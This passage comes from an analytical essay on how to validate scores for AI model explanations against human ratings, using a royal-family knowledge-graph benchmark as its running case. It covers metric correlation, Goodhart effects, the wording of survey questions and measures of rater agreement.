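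So ΔBLEU's 0.484 is evidence that it can be used to judge which of two chatbots is better overall, which is what Galley and colleagues wanted it for. It is very little evidence that ΔBLEU can be used to judge a single reply. A weighted score for family trees could likewise rank explanation methods correctly but be useless for deciding whether a particular explanation of Marie Anne's grandmother is clear.

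### What carries over to explanations of a model

The evidence for discounting mediocre chatbot replies carries over to some degree, because the royal family weights also give mediocre items partial credit. With chatbot replies, partial credit worked better than dropping the mediocre ones or counting them in full.

The penalty is harder to transfer because a reference with a weight of −0.7 is a bad reply, whereas the least intuitive explanation of a family link is still correct. The GRAINSACK library therefore penalizes correct explanations when it assigns −1 to unintuitive ones. A closer equivalent would be to have people also rate wrong explanations, such as one that names the wrong husband for Richeza of Poland, and give those negative weights.

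Explanation methods also have the problem that led Galley and colleagues to exclude retrieval systems. They pick existing facts from a graph, so a completely correct answer is of a kind that people have already rated. New ratings of these answers would largely repeat the old survey. A fair test would report the completely correct answers separately and concentrate on the incomplete and partly wrong ones, where the formula has to do more than look up a weight.

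Using the family trees would cost less. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz point out that ΔBLEU becomes impractical as the number of conversations grows, because each conversation needs its own rated references. Having people rate rules instead avoids this, and the money saved could pay for ratings of the methods' outputs.

Readers can judge a chatbot's reply from the text alone, but an explanation also has to be faithful to the model. Agreement with human ratings cannot establish this, however good the test.

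### Automatic scores and human ratings of explanations

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues ran a similar comparison for question answering. They used HotpotQA, a test in which a system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and explains its answer by picking out the sentences that support it. The scores are unweighted, so every sentence in the answer key counts equally.

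The researchers took ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and built five artificial ones, including one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated 25 answers from one system. For each one, they judged whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide that, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer. Afterwards they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

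The automatic scores were precision, recall, F1 and exact match, each calculated for the answer, for the supporting sentences and for both together. The researchers added two measures of length and a measure of how much the answer text appears inside the explanation and not outside it. Most correlations with human ratings were below 0.5.

This is weak, but perhaps less weak than it looks. The figures are Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than Spearman correlations on the same data. ΔBLEU's Spearman correlation of 0.484, for example, is only 0.342 as a Kendall correlation, and Galley and colleagues were fairly satisfied with that result. Schuff and colleagues also appear to have correlated individual raters' sessions, which are noisier than averages. Their published averages for the 15 systems give a Kendall correlation of about 0.6 between usability and joint F1, which determines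 the leaderboard ranking.

Some individual cases look worse for joint F1. The answer key has a perfect score by definition, yet seven of the ten real systems got higher usability ratings. One artificial system gave the right answer and then returned every sentence it had read, about 41 on average. Its joint F1 was 0.12, but its usability rating was 85.8 out of 100, against 83.3 for the key. With five raters per system, that 2.5-point difference is too small to be meaningful, so the large gap in joint F1 corresponded to no clear gap in usability. People did find the key's explanations somewhat more helpful (6.2 against 5.6 out of 7).

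Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) also found weak agreement between automatic scores and human ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They studied explanations that show what would have to change for a model to give a different answer, such as which features of a mushroom would have to differ for the model to classify it as edible instead of poisonous. They had 167 people rate 85 explanations from three datasets and compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. Across all the explanations, only one score had a significant correlation with overall quality, at 0.307. Some correlations changed direction between datasets. For example, a measure of how independent the changed features are correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity levels.

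Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores, and most of the resulting models predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average rating. None of the seven scores used weights from human ratings, so the study doesn't show whether weighting would have helped.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Detecting an improvement between two scores, such as a correlation of 0.484 rather than 0.343, would take roughly 540 outputs per score for 80% power if each score were tested on different outputs. Testing both scores on the same outputs would take fewer, but probably still far more than 30.

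Developers rarely validate their scores by a common standard. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of scores for generated text, describes validations that differ in their tasks, correlation measures and quality of human ratings. Even so, all nine people interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) said that automatic scoring of explanations was becoming popular, although participants also found the scores hard to interpret and verify.

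### How a score loses value once people tune systems to it

A score that passes the test once may fail it later. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the HotpotQA leaderboard by calculating the correlation between joint F1 and human ratings over a moving 12-month window of submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative.

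This fits Goodhart's law, but each window contains only a few systems, because the ten real systems are spread over several years. If the later systems also had similar scores, the correlation could have fallen because there was little difference to detect. The five highest-scoring systems all have a joint F1 between 0.71 and 0.77.

The evidence that people can inflate a score on purpose is stronger. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined a score called comprehensiveness, which measures how far a model's confidence falls when the words an explanation highlights are removed. They added a detector that recognizes texts with missing words and lowers the model's confidence on them. For one explanation method, this raised the score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations. The score for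 randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65.

Tuning does not always do this much damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the harm depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. The effect is very weak if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if extreme errors are common enough, the options with the highest scores tend to be worse. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports a more reassuring experiment, in which explanations tuned directly to two scores also did well on most of four others. However, all of these scores assume that changing important words should change the prediction, and none of them is a human rating.

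Hsia and colleagues' trick would not work on the royal family trees, because the score there doesn't involve running the network on altered inputs. But the rules and their weights are public, so a program could get a high score more easily by looking up which rules apply to a predicted link and returning the explanation with the highest weight. It would get the best possible score under the formula that compares one explanation at a time, without consulting the network whose predictions it was supposed to explain.

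Schuff and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and periodically retesting each one against people. For the family trees, this retest is due when someone builds a new explanation method with access to the published weights.

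## What the rating question measures

Any new ratings of the family explanations will depend on what people think they are rating, and descriptions of the original survey differ on this. Halliwell writes that respondents scored each explanation by how intuitive it was. According to the abstract of *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations*, they scored it "based on their understanding of the explanation". Gandon and colleagues use both descriptions, and the conclusion of the short paper by Halliwell and colleagues refers to "explanation simplicity". These descriptions are not interchangeable, because a person can understand an explanation perfectly and still find it a strange one to give.

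### Four questions behind one score

Someone who rates an explanation 4 out of 5 could be answering any of four questions. For example, one explanation of Albert III's marriage to Richeza of Poland is Richeza's marriage to Albert III, under the rule that X is married to Y if Y is married to X.

| Question | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it easy to understand? | Yes | It is a single fact, and everyone knows that marriage goes both ways. |
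| Is it a good reason to believe the fact? | Unclear | The conclusion is certain to follow, but anyone who doubted the marriage would doubt the reversed version too. |
| Is it how I would explain it? | No | Most people would mention how the couple met or why their families wanted an alliance. |
| Is it why the model made the prediction? | Quite possibly | DistMult gives a link and its reverse the same score, so training on one raises the score of the other. |

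Careful raters could therefore give this rule anything from 1 to 5. An average of 3 might mean that everyone found the rule mediocre, or that half the raters answered the question about understanding and the other half asked themselves what they would say. Recruiting more people would only give a more precise average of answers to different questions. Nobody can answer the question about the model without knowing something about how the network scores links.

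*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists comprehensibility, coherence and faithfulness as separate qualities. A comprehensible explanation is easy to understand, and the paper gives "intuitive" as an example. A coherent explanation fits what the reader already knows about the subject. In everyday speech, "intuitive" covers both comprehensible and coherent.

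Which quality matters most depends on what the explanation is for. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts and 32 crowdworkers with investments of their own to rate the importance of 12 qualities from 1 to 5. Overall, faithfulness came first (4.31), comprehensibility sixth (3.96) and coherence tenth (3.46). Comprehensibility was rated slightly higher than faithfulness for a user who wants to find out what an AI system can do (4.24 against 4.10), but much lower for someone auditing the system (3.60 against 4.66). If the royal family weights measure comprehensibility, they suit that user much better than the auditor.

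Liao and colleagues also criticize studies that ask which explanation is "better" without giving a purpose. The remedy is to state the purpose and define the quality being rated. They trained their crowdworkers on each definition by showing two explanations of a film recommendation, asking which fitted the definition better, and then revealing the answer. But workers needed only six right answers out of 12 to pass, which someone guessing would manage about 61% of the time.

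### A question that respondents could not answer

In *KGExplainer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a survey whose question did not match the available information. KGExplainer explains a predicted link by searching for a connected group of facts between its two entities. The researchers picked 20 predicted family links at random and asked people to choose the best of four explanations for each. The explanations came one each from KGExplainer; Kelpie, which returns separate facts; and DRUM and PaGE-Link, which return paths from one person to the other.

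The respondents were students and professors, some of whom knew nothing about knowledge graphs. At least three people judged each link. They clearly preferred KGExplainer's explanation, choosing it in 65 of 78 judgements (83.3%), compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

The meaning of the preference is less clear. Ma and colleagues asked for "the best explanation of Why the model predicts this relationship". But respondents saw only the predicted link and the four explanations, drawn as small graphs without the methods' names. They had no information about the model, such as whether its prediction would change without a particular fact, so they could only choose the explanation they found clearest or most convincing. Ma and colleagues conclude that KGExplainer is better at finding explanations that people understand. This is a reasonable reading of the votes, but the question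 was about why the model predicted the link.

A better question would ask for something respondents can judge from the information on the screen, such as "Which of these facts give you the best reason to believe that person 2 is the father of person 5?" Finding out whether the model used those facts requires testing the model.

### How expectations change a rating

People also bring their own ideas of what an explanation should contain. In *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people to imagine that they owned a car dealership and were trying out an AI system that judged whether cars were acceptable. The system was a logistic regression model, which adds up a number for each feature of the car. For each of four cars, participants guessed the system's verdict, saw the actual verdict, and rated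 three explanations of it on seven-point scales.

The simple explanation named only the most influential features, for example that the car seats four and has a medium safety rating. The conservative explanation added a feature that counted against the verdict, such as a high price, and a change that would have reversed the verdict. The unifying explanation added the number of similar cars that got the same verdict.

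Participants then marked any expected features that were missing. When an explanation left out the buying price, at least 75% of them marked it as missing. Conservative explanations with an expected feature missing averaged 5.05 for how much people liked them, against 5.86 for those with nothing missing. The average ratings for completeness were 4.84 and 5.76. The algorithm had left these features out because they had too little influence on the verdict, so people rated explanations lower for omitting features that mattered more to them than to the model's verdict.

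The size of this effect is uncertain because participants marked the missing features after giving their ratings. Someone who already disliked an explanation may have looked harder for missing features. A better design would ask people for their own reasons before showing them any explanation. For the family trees, researchers could ask "How would you explain that Anne of Austria is Marie Anne's grandmother?" and only then collect ratings. They could then check whether each person's ratings simply reflect how well the explanations match that person's own answer.

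#### Agreeing with the prediction

Ratings can also depend on whether the participant correctly guessed the verdict being explained. Participants guessed the verdict on the car correctly in 84% of the responses. In these cases, the three types of explanation averaged between 5.28 and 5.73 for how much they encouraged people to act on the verdict. When the guess was wrong, the averages were between 4.32 and 4.84. Ratings of completeness hardly changed, so the effect seems to depend on the question asked.

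When the guess was right, people rated the two longer explanations significantly above the simple one for completeness, understanding, encouragement to act and liking. When the guess was wrong, only the difference in liking was significant, but this may just reflect the small sample. Maruf and colleagues report 35 such responses, but 16% of 160 responses is about 25, and the published averages also fit 25.

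*Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) found a similar effect with films. Crowdworkers recommended films to strangers and explained their choices, and the recipients rated the explanations. Explanations got much higher ratings when the recipient had enjoyed the film or wanted to watch it. Ratings also differed substantially with whether the recipient had already seen the film, and Balog and Radlinski advise using only unseen films.

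A survey can reduce this bias by including both right and wrong predictions, recording whether each rater agrees with them, and reporting the two groups separately. The royal family respondents rated rules whose conclusions they could take as true, so their ratings don't measure how people react when a clear explanation supports a false link, a case where it could do harm.

### Rating a rule or a concrete example

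Asking people to rate general rules instead of individual examples made the royal family survey cheap, but it may also have changed what they judged. One rule says that Y is X's brother if they share a parent. Someone who reads this as a general statement may think of sisters and half-brothers and give it a low score. Someone who reads that a particular prince is a princess's brother because both are children of Louis XIV already knows that he is her brother, and may never think of the exceptions. So people are more likely to ask whether the reason is sound when they rate a general rule, and whether they would give that reason themselves when they rate an example.

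Examples also introduce bias. The film ratings show that people's feelings about an item affect what they think of its explanation, and feelings about a famous king might do the same. Ma and colleagues' survey seems to have avoided this, since their illustration of it identifies people only by number. But "person 2 is the father of person 5" is harder to picture than the same statement with names.

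A sensible compromise would be to write several examples of each rule, using invented names in the examples, and give them to different raters. If the scores for examples of the same rule differ about as much as the scores for different rules, one weight per rule is too crude.

### Showing explanations together or one at a time

The royal family respondents saw all the explanations for a predicate together. This makes it easier to notice that one is clumsier than another, but it can also lead respondents to rate the explanations against each other, so that a decent one may look poor beside an excellent one. They also had fewer explanations to compare for a spouse than for a parent, so a weight of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for both predicates.

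This problem is worse in Maruf and colleagues' study. The simple explanation always appeared next to two others that contained all of its information and more. It scored 3.71 for completeness, compared with 5.02 for the conservative explanation and 4.78 for the unifying one. People who saw only the simple explanation might not have noticed that anything was missing.

Balog and Radlinski compared two designs. In one, 84 recipients saw a single film with its explanation and answered questions about it. In the other, 88 recipients saw three films with three explanations and answered one set of questions about all of them. They compared explanations written for seven purposes, plus a neutral plot summary, on seven questions. With one film at a time, 20 of the 56 average ratings were significantly below the best rating for that question, compared with only seven when recipients saw three films.

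This is good evidence against asking for one score for a whole group of explanations, but weaker evidence against showing explanations side by side and scoring each one, as the royal family survey appears to have done. Researchers could test whether showing explanations side by side changes the scores by giving half the raters one explanation at a time and the other half the full set. Including the same few explanations in every set would also help researchers put the predicates on a common scale.

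Order can matter too, because people may favor whatever they read first or compare everything with it. Maruf and colleagues changed the positions of the three explanations between cars, but every participant saw the same arrangement for a given car. With four cars and three positions, no arrangement could put each type in each position equally often. Balog and Radlinski varied the order of both the explanations and the questions from person to person. A survey of family rules could easily do the same, and recording the order would let researchers check whether it affected the scores.

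### Scales, rankings and choices

A rating scale lets people say that all the explanations are good or that none of them is, but people use scales differently. One person may never give a 5, and another may agree with almost any positive statement. To address the second problem, Balog and Radlinski paired each statement with a negative version. For example, recipients rated both "helps me to trust the recommendation" and "does not seem credible". The researchers removed people who repeatedly contradicted themselves. Among the rest, the consistency of the paired answers ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 on Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency.

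Choices and rankings avoid differences in how people use a scale, but they provide different amounts of information. Four explanations form six pairs. Choosing the best one settles three pairs, since it beats each of the others. Choosing both the best and the worst, called a best-worst choice, settles five. A full ranking settles all six but takes more effort, especially with nine explanations. Researchers could split the nine into overlapping groups of four and ask for a best-worst choice in each.

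None of these formats shows how good the winner is. If everyone slightly prefers one explanation, it gets 100% of the votes even if they all find it confusing. Similar explanations can also split the vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer a chain of parents, but the survey offers three versions of that chain and one explanation of another kind. The three chains might get 20% each and lose to the other explanation, which only 40% prefer.

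KGExplainer's 83.3% shows only how often its explanation beat the particular alternatives it was compared with, so it cannot serve as a relevance weight of 0.83. A scale with a description of each point would make more sense for weights, with a best-worst choice added to check the order.

### Length and layout

Longer explanations often contain more information, so it is hard to tell whether people are rewarding the length or the information. In Maruf and colleagues' example, the simple explanation has 21 words, the conservative one 48 and the unifying one 46. People's average liking ratings for the three types were 3.40, 5.21 and 5.18, respectively. The two longer types add quite different information but got almost the same rating. We would expect this if people simply preferred longer explanations, although they may have found both additions equally useful. Maruf and colleagues left length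 out of their analysis because it was closely tied to the type of explanation.

KGExplainer's success raises the same question. On the family data, one version of the method returned an average of 9.8 facts at the setting that gave the best automatic scores, while PaGE-Link returned 3.1. Length cannot easily explain KGExplainer's advantage over Kelpie, which returned 8.3, but Kelpie's facts need not connect to one another and may have looked disorganized when drawn as a graph. Ma and colleagues had a useful control, a version of their method that picks random connected facts, but they used it in their automatic tests and not in the survey. If people had often chosen the random version too, that would have shown that a large connected graph was enough to win votes.

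For the royal family rules, the bias could be in the opposite direction. If respondents took "intuitive" to mean "simple", they may have given high scores to single facts and lower scores to chains. Researchers could check this by comparing each rule's weight with its number of triples. If the number of triples predicted the weights well, a program could calculate the weights without asking anybody.

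### Useful explanations and empty ones

A survey can also include explanations that contain no useful information. If people rate these highly, the question is not measuring usefulness. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tried this with chess puzzles. The solutions relied on forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, or pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one.

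Participants practiced on up to ten puzzles. When they made a mistake, an AI assistant recommended the right move. One group got only the move. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations. Everyone then took a five-puzzle test without help, and rated the practice, the assistant and the power of its explanations on seven-point scales.

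The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the three measures, and the useful explanations even appeared to score slightly lower for explanatory power. The test results were different. Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle as 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), so fast solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
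| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

A test score of 0.129 is equivalent to solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds, and 0.102 to two moves and 48 seconds. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between useful explanations and none was not, so the experiment does not establish that explaining the moves taught people more than just showing them.

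With about 32 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the ratings as evidence that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation. The test scores have weaknesses too. The researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, although they kept a similar share in each group. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, and the analysis appears to treat the attempts as independent, which would make the differences in scores look more certain than they are.

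The display may also have affected satisfaction. Whenever the assistant gave an explanation, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment. The group without explanations could continue the puzzle sooner, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the interruption annoyed the others. Giving every group the same pause would remove this difference.

Each person also saw only one kind of explanation. The sentence about the fork would surely look more informative than the empty one if people saw them side by side. Showing explanations one at a time prevents unfair comparisons, but it can leave people with nothing to judge an explanation against.

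Balog and Radlinski's plot summaries show that a more specific question can help. The summaries were the same for every recipient and gave no reason for the recommendation, yet they were among the highest-rated explanations for persuasiveness and trust. When raters were asked whether the text revealed the reasoning behind the recommendation, the summaries came last in the one-film design, scoring 2.76 out of 4, compared with 3.37 for the best group. But 2.76 is still high for a text that contained no reasoning about the recipient.

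The royal family survey could have used a control like this, such as "Anne of Austria is Marie Anne's grandmother because they belong to the same family". Its score would show how much credit people give to any sentence that looks like an explanation. The reversed marriage is nearly as uninformative as this control, since it only restates the fact.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one general rating with a list of specific questions. This helps only if people's answers vary from question to question. In Balog and Radlinski's study, ratings on five questions rose and fell together: persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, helping people make good decisions, and helping them decide quickly. Those questions may therefore partly have measured whether people liked the explanation. The questions about reasoning and about whether the explanation let people correct the system's assumptions were more distinct.

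*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. Evaluators first establish the task, the audience and the goal, then answer yes-or-no questions. An explanation must state a choice, give a reason, and be grammatical, cohesive, coherent, concise, well worded and appropriate to the context. If it passes, the evaluators check whether it offers evidence and whether that evidence is plausible. A further step covers attempts to persuade the reader.

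Galvan-Sosa and colleagues applied the rubric to explanations by people and by language models. They rated few explanations as bad, but the language models' explanations that failed the basic checks usually failed for being too long-winded. Maruf and colleagues' participants, who were not asked about conciseness, preferred the longer explanations. The two studies used very different texts and raters, but the question plausibly affected the results too.

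The rubric puts its basic checks first, and an explanation that fails any of them is rated bad without further evaluation. A wordy explanation with excellent evidence therefore gets the same verdict as a wordy one with none. This would be a problem if researchers used the rubric to set weights, so it would be better to ask every question and keep the answers separate.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out faithfulness because they wanted a rubric for explanations in general. Leaving it out would also suit a survey of family rules, because raters can't see how the model works. They could instead answer three yes-or-no questions: whether they understood the explanation at once, whether it would convince someone who doubted the fact, and whether they would give it themselves. Suppose that for the reversed marriage, 95% of raters said yes to the first question, 40% to the second and 15% to the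 third. The average would be 0.5, the same as for an explanation that got 50% on every question. A benchmark that kept the three figures separate could weight the explanation by 0.95 when testing whether explanations are easy to follow, and by 0.15 when testing whether they resemble the ones people would give.

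## How far raters agree

Each weight in the royal family benchmark is an average of the opinions of up to 42 people, which doesn't show how far they agreed. Neither the two-page paper by Halliwell and colleagues nor the French summary by Gandon and colleagues reports a measure of agreement or the individual ratings.

The weights put some limits on how much raters can have disagreed, because strong disagreement is possible only for rules with middling weights. If people rated from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted 1 from each average and divided by 4, a weight of 0.9 means an average of 4.6, so at most 10% of respondents can have given the rule a 1. With a weight of 0.5, up to half of them can have done so.

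### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two people rate five explanations from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | First rater | Second rater | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of identical ratings, here one in five, or 20%. We would also expect 20% if the second rater had given the same five scores in random order. By this measure the raters agree no more than they would by chance, although both clearly prefer A and B to D and E. Percentage agreement works for yes-or-no questions but ignores most of the information in ordered ratings. It can also overstate agreement, because two people who give nearly everything a 4 will usually match.

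*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance. The usual version for ordered ratings squares the differences:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between ratings of the same explanation ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the table, the average squared difference is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. To find the difference expected by chance, we pair every score from the first rater with every score from the second. The 25 pairs have an average squared difference of 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.8. This measure suits two raters, or one rater and a reference answer. Squaring makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement, which assumes that the steps on the scale are about equal.

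*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form but calculates chance from all the ratings pooled, regardless of who gave them. The 45 pairs among the ten ratings have an average squared difference of 4.44, so alpha is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 4.44 = 0.82. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits surveys in which each person rates only some of the explanations. It also has an ordinal version for scales whose steps may not be equal.

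The *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between the explanations. For two raters, its simplest version is (B − W) ÷ (B + W). Here B, twice the variance of the five average ratings, is 4.5, and W, the average variance within each pair of ratings, is 0.4, so the correlation is 4.1 ÷ 4.9 = 0.84. It is the natural choice when researchers plan to average the ratings, because they can calculate the reliability of the average from it.

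Versions of the intraclass correlation differ in whether they count a rater's strictness as disagreement. If everyone rates every explanation, a person who always rates one point lower reduces all the averages equally without changing their order, so a version that ignores strictness is enough to rank the explanations. If different people rate different explanations, one explanation may get a low average because its raters were strict. The measure should then count strictness as disagreement, as the version above does.

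Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation all depend on how much the explanations differ in quality. Suppose one person rates four explanations 4, 4, 3 and 3, and another rates them 4, 3, 4 and 3. Their ratings never differ by more than a point, but kappa is 0. A low value can therefore mean that the raters judged the explanations differently, or just that the explanations were similar in quality.

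### Why low agreement can still give a stable average

Agreement between individuals is a separate matter from the reliability of their average. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two:

reliability of the mean = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater, which the intraclass correlation estimates, and *n* is the number of raters. If *r* is only 0.2, the mean of five raters has a reliability of 0.56, and the mean of 42 has a reliability of 0.91.

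A single-rater reliability of 0.2 means that 20% of the variance in the ratings comes from the explanations and 80% from personal differences and carelessness. Averaging over 42 people does not change the 20% but divides the 80% by 42, leaving about 2%. The explanations then account for 20/22, or 91%, of the variance in the averaged ratings.

A reliability of 0.91 means that the averages from another 42 people should correlate with the first set at about 0.91. The royal family weights could therefore be quite stable even if the respondents agreed very little. (Reliability concerns the pattern across all the rules, and any one weight still has a sampling error.)

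A stable average can still predict an individual reader's opinion poorly. With *r* at 0.2, a new person's ratings would correlate with the 42 raters' average ratings at only about 0.43. This matters less to a developer who uses the weights to choose explanations for a large audience than to one who wants to satisfy a particular user.

The formula also assumes that personal differences are independent and that the new raters come from the same population as the old ones. If the wording of a rule misled most respondents, recruiting more people would produce highly reliable ratings that reflect the same misunderstanding.

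### What a stable average can hide

If half of the raters give an explanation 1 and half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as for an explanation that everyone rates 3. Both explanations get the same weight, so an explanation method earns the same credit for returning either. Another large group with the same mix of opinions would produce about the same average.

Half of the readers find one explanation very good and the rest find it bad, while everyone finds the other passable. Publishing the standard deviation beside each weight would show this difference, since it is 2 for the explanation that divides readers and 0 for the other. The share of people who gave a 4 or 5 is easier to interpret, at 50% and 0% respectively.

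A clearer question would fix disagreement caused by raters reading it differently. If raters understood the question the same way and still disagreed, the problem is the single weight.

### The PASTA dataset

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) provides agreement figures for a much larger set of ratings. Its PASTA dataset covers explanations of image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. Some explanations are saliency maps, which color the parts of the picture that influenced the prediction. Others list concepts, such as "wheel" or "headlight" for a car, with a number for each one's importance.

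The researchers applied 20 explanation methods to several classifiers on 1,000 images, which gave 46 possible explanations per image. They sampled about 21 explanations for each image. Five people rated each sampled explanation on six questions with a five-point scale, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

Only 24 people did all this work. They lived in India, were aged 19 to 37, and were trained in deep learning and explanation methods. The researchers also held weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Kazmierczak and colleagues write that each annotator was asked to rate 147 explanations, but dividing the total among them gives about 4,400 each. The 147 may be the size of one batch.

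To measure agreement, the researchers took the mode (the most common of the five ratings) as the reference answer and compared it with a randomly selected annotator's score.

| Question | Kappa with the mode | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.849 | 0.415 |
| 2. Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.845 | 0.429 |
| 3. Is it easy to understand? | 0.731 | 0.562 |
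| 4. Could many people understand it, whatever their background? | 0.748 | 0.478 |
| 5. How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.848 | 0.509 |
| 6. How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.796 | 0.299 |

The average score was 2.83 for the first question and 3.46 for the third, so people often found an explanation easy to understand even when it wasn't the one they would give. For example, a map that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat" is easy to understand, even though it is wrong.

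Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on questions 3 and 4 to their subjectivity. This is probably part of the reason, but the spread of the answers also matters. Raters came closest to the mode on question 6, yet its kappa is lower than that of question 1 because its answers varied less, which made chance agreement higher. The published figures imply that the difference expected by chance is about 2.7 for question 1, 1.9 for question 4 and 1.5 for question 6. If the answers to question 4 had varied as much as those to question 1, the same disagreements would have given a kappa of about 0.83 instead of 0.75. Most of the apparent drop in agreement from question 1 to question 4 therefore comes from the narrower spread of answers.

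### Why agreement with the mode is too high

The figures from 0.73 to 0.85 overstate agreement because each annotator helped to choose the mode, which raises agreement even when the ratings contain no information. Suppose five people pick scores from 1 to 5 at random. The most common score appears 2.29 times on average, so a randomly selected person matches it 46% of the time. They would match a score they had no part in choosing only 20% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa would be about 0.32 instead of 0, if ties for the mode are broken at random.

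We can roughly estimate how much comparing raters with the mode inflates kappa in PASTA by assuming that each rater either gives a shared answer or picks a score at random. A kappa of 0.85 with the mode then corresponds to about 0.72 between two raters, and 0.73 corresponds to about 0.53. These numbers are only approximate, because real raters miss by one point more often than by four. Even the lower value would be respectable, since the mean of five ratings would then have a reliability of about 0.85.

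Comparing each person with the others removes the inflation. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, correlate each person's answer with the average of everyone else's and then average these correlations. Random ratings would score about 0. The result still depends on group size, because a larger group has a steadier average. If any two people correlate at 0.2, each person correlates at 0.32 with the average of four others and at 0.43 with the average of 41 others. Studies that use this measure should therefore report the number of raters and, ideally, the average correlation between pairs.

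Measures that researchers design for one study are even harder to compare. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 between people on the type of an explanation and 0.878 on the individual questions in their rubric. They argue that standard measures don't suit a rubric in which each level builds on the one below, so they created a measure that penalizes disagreements according to the level. But most explanations fell into the same type, which makes high agreement easy to reach. They noticed this when they tested language models as evaluators, because the models tended to choose that type. The model they eventually chose scored 0.841 for explanation types on this measure and only 0.476 on a stricter one, so the agreement of 0.86 between people is not comparable with a kappa of 0.85.

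### When disagreement is error

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or misunderstanding. Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, had 31 people rate 900 saliency maps for distorted images on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". They removed two people whose average score for an explanation method was more than two standard deviations from the group's.

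With a normal distribution, about one person in 22 falls that far from the average even if everyone is careful. A study with 31 people would lose one or two to this rule for each explanation method, so removing two is not evidence that either was careless. The rule also makes the remaining raters look more alike than the original group was.

Yu and colleagues had a better reason than most to treat disagreement as error, because they told people what counted as a good map. A good map highlighted the object if the classifier was right, and something else if it was wrong. The second rule is easy to forget because it asks people to mark down a map for highlighting the true object. Ratings did vary more for images that the classifier got wrong. Some raters may have followed the rule while others followed their instincts, but opinions could also have varied more because these images were harder.

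Asking people to rate a few explanations twice, some days apart, would help separate error from opinion. Someone who gives the reversed marriage a 1 both times probably means it, while someone who gives it a 1 and then a 5 is adding noise. It is much easier to defend removing raters for being inconsistent than for disagreeing with the majority.

### When groups of raters differ

Disagreement can also vary systematically with what raters know. A computer scientist who knows that DistMult ignores the direction of a link may find the reversed marriage an excellent explanation, while someone without that knowledge may see only the same fact repeated.

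Suppose computer scientists would give the reversed-marriage rule a weight of 0.9 and other people would give it 0.3, while both groups would give a second rule 0.6. With 30 computer scientists and 12 others, the reversed-marriage rule averages 0.73 and ranks above the second rule. With 12 computer scientists and 30 others, it averages 0.47 and ranks below it. The ranking then depends on who answered the survey. Halliwell and colleagues recruited people with and without a computer science background, but they published one average for everybody and did not report the size of each group.

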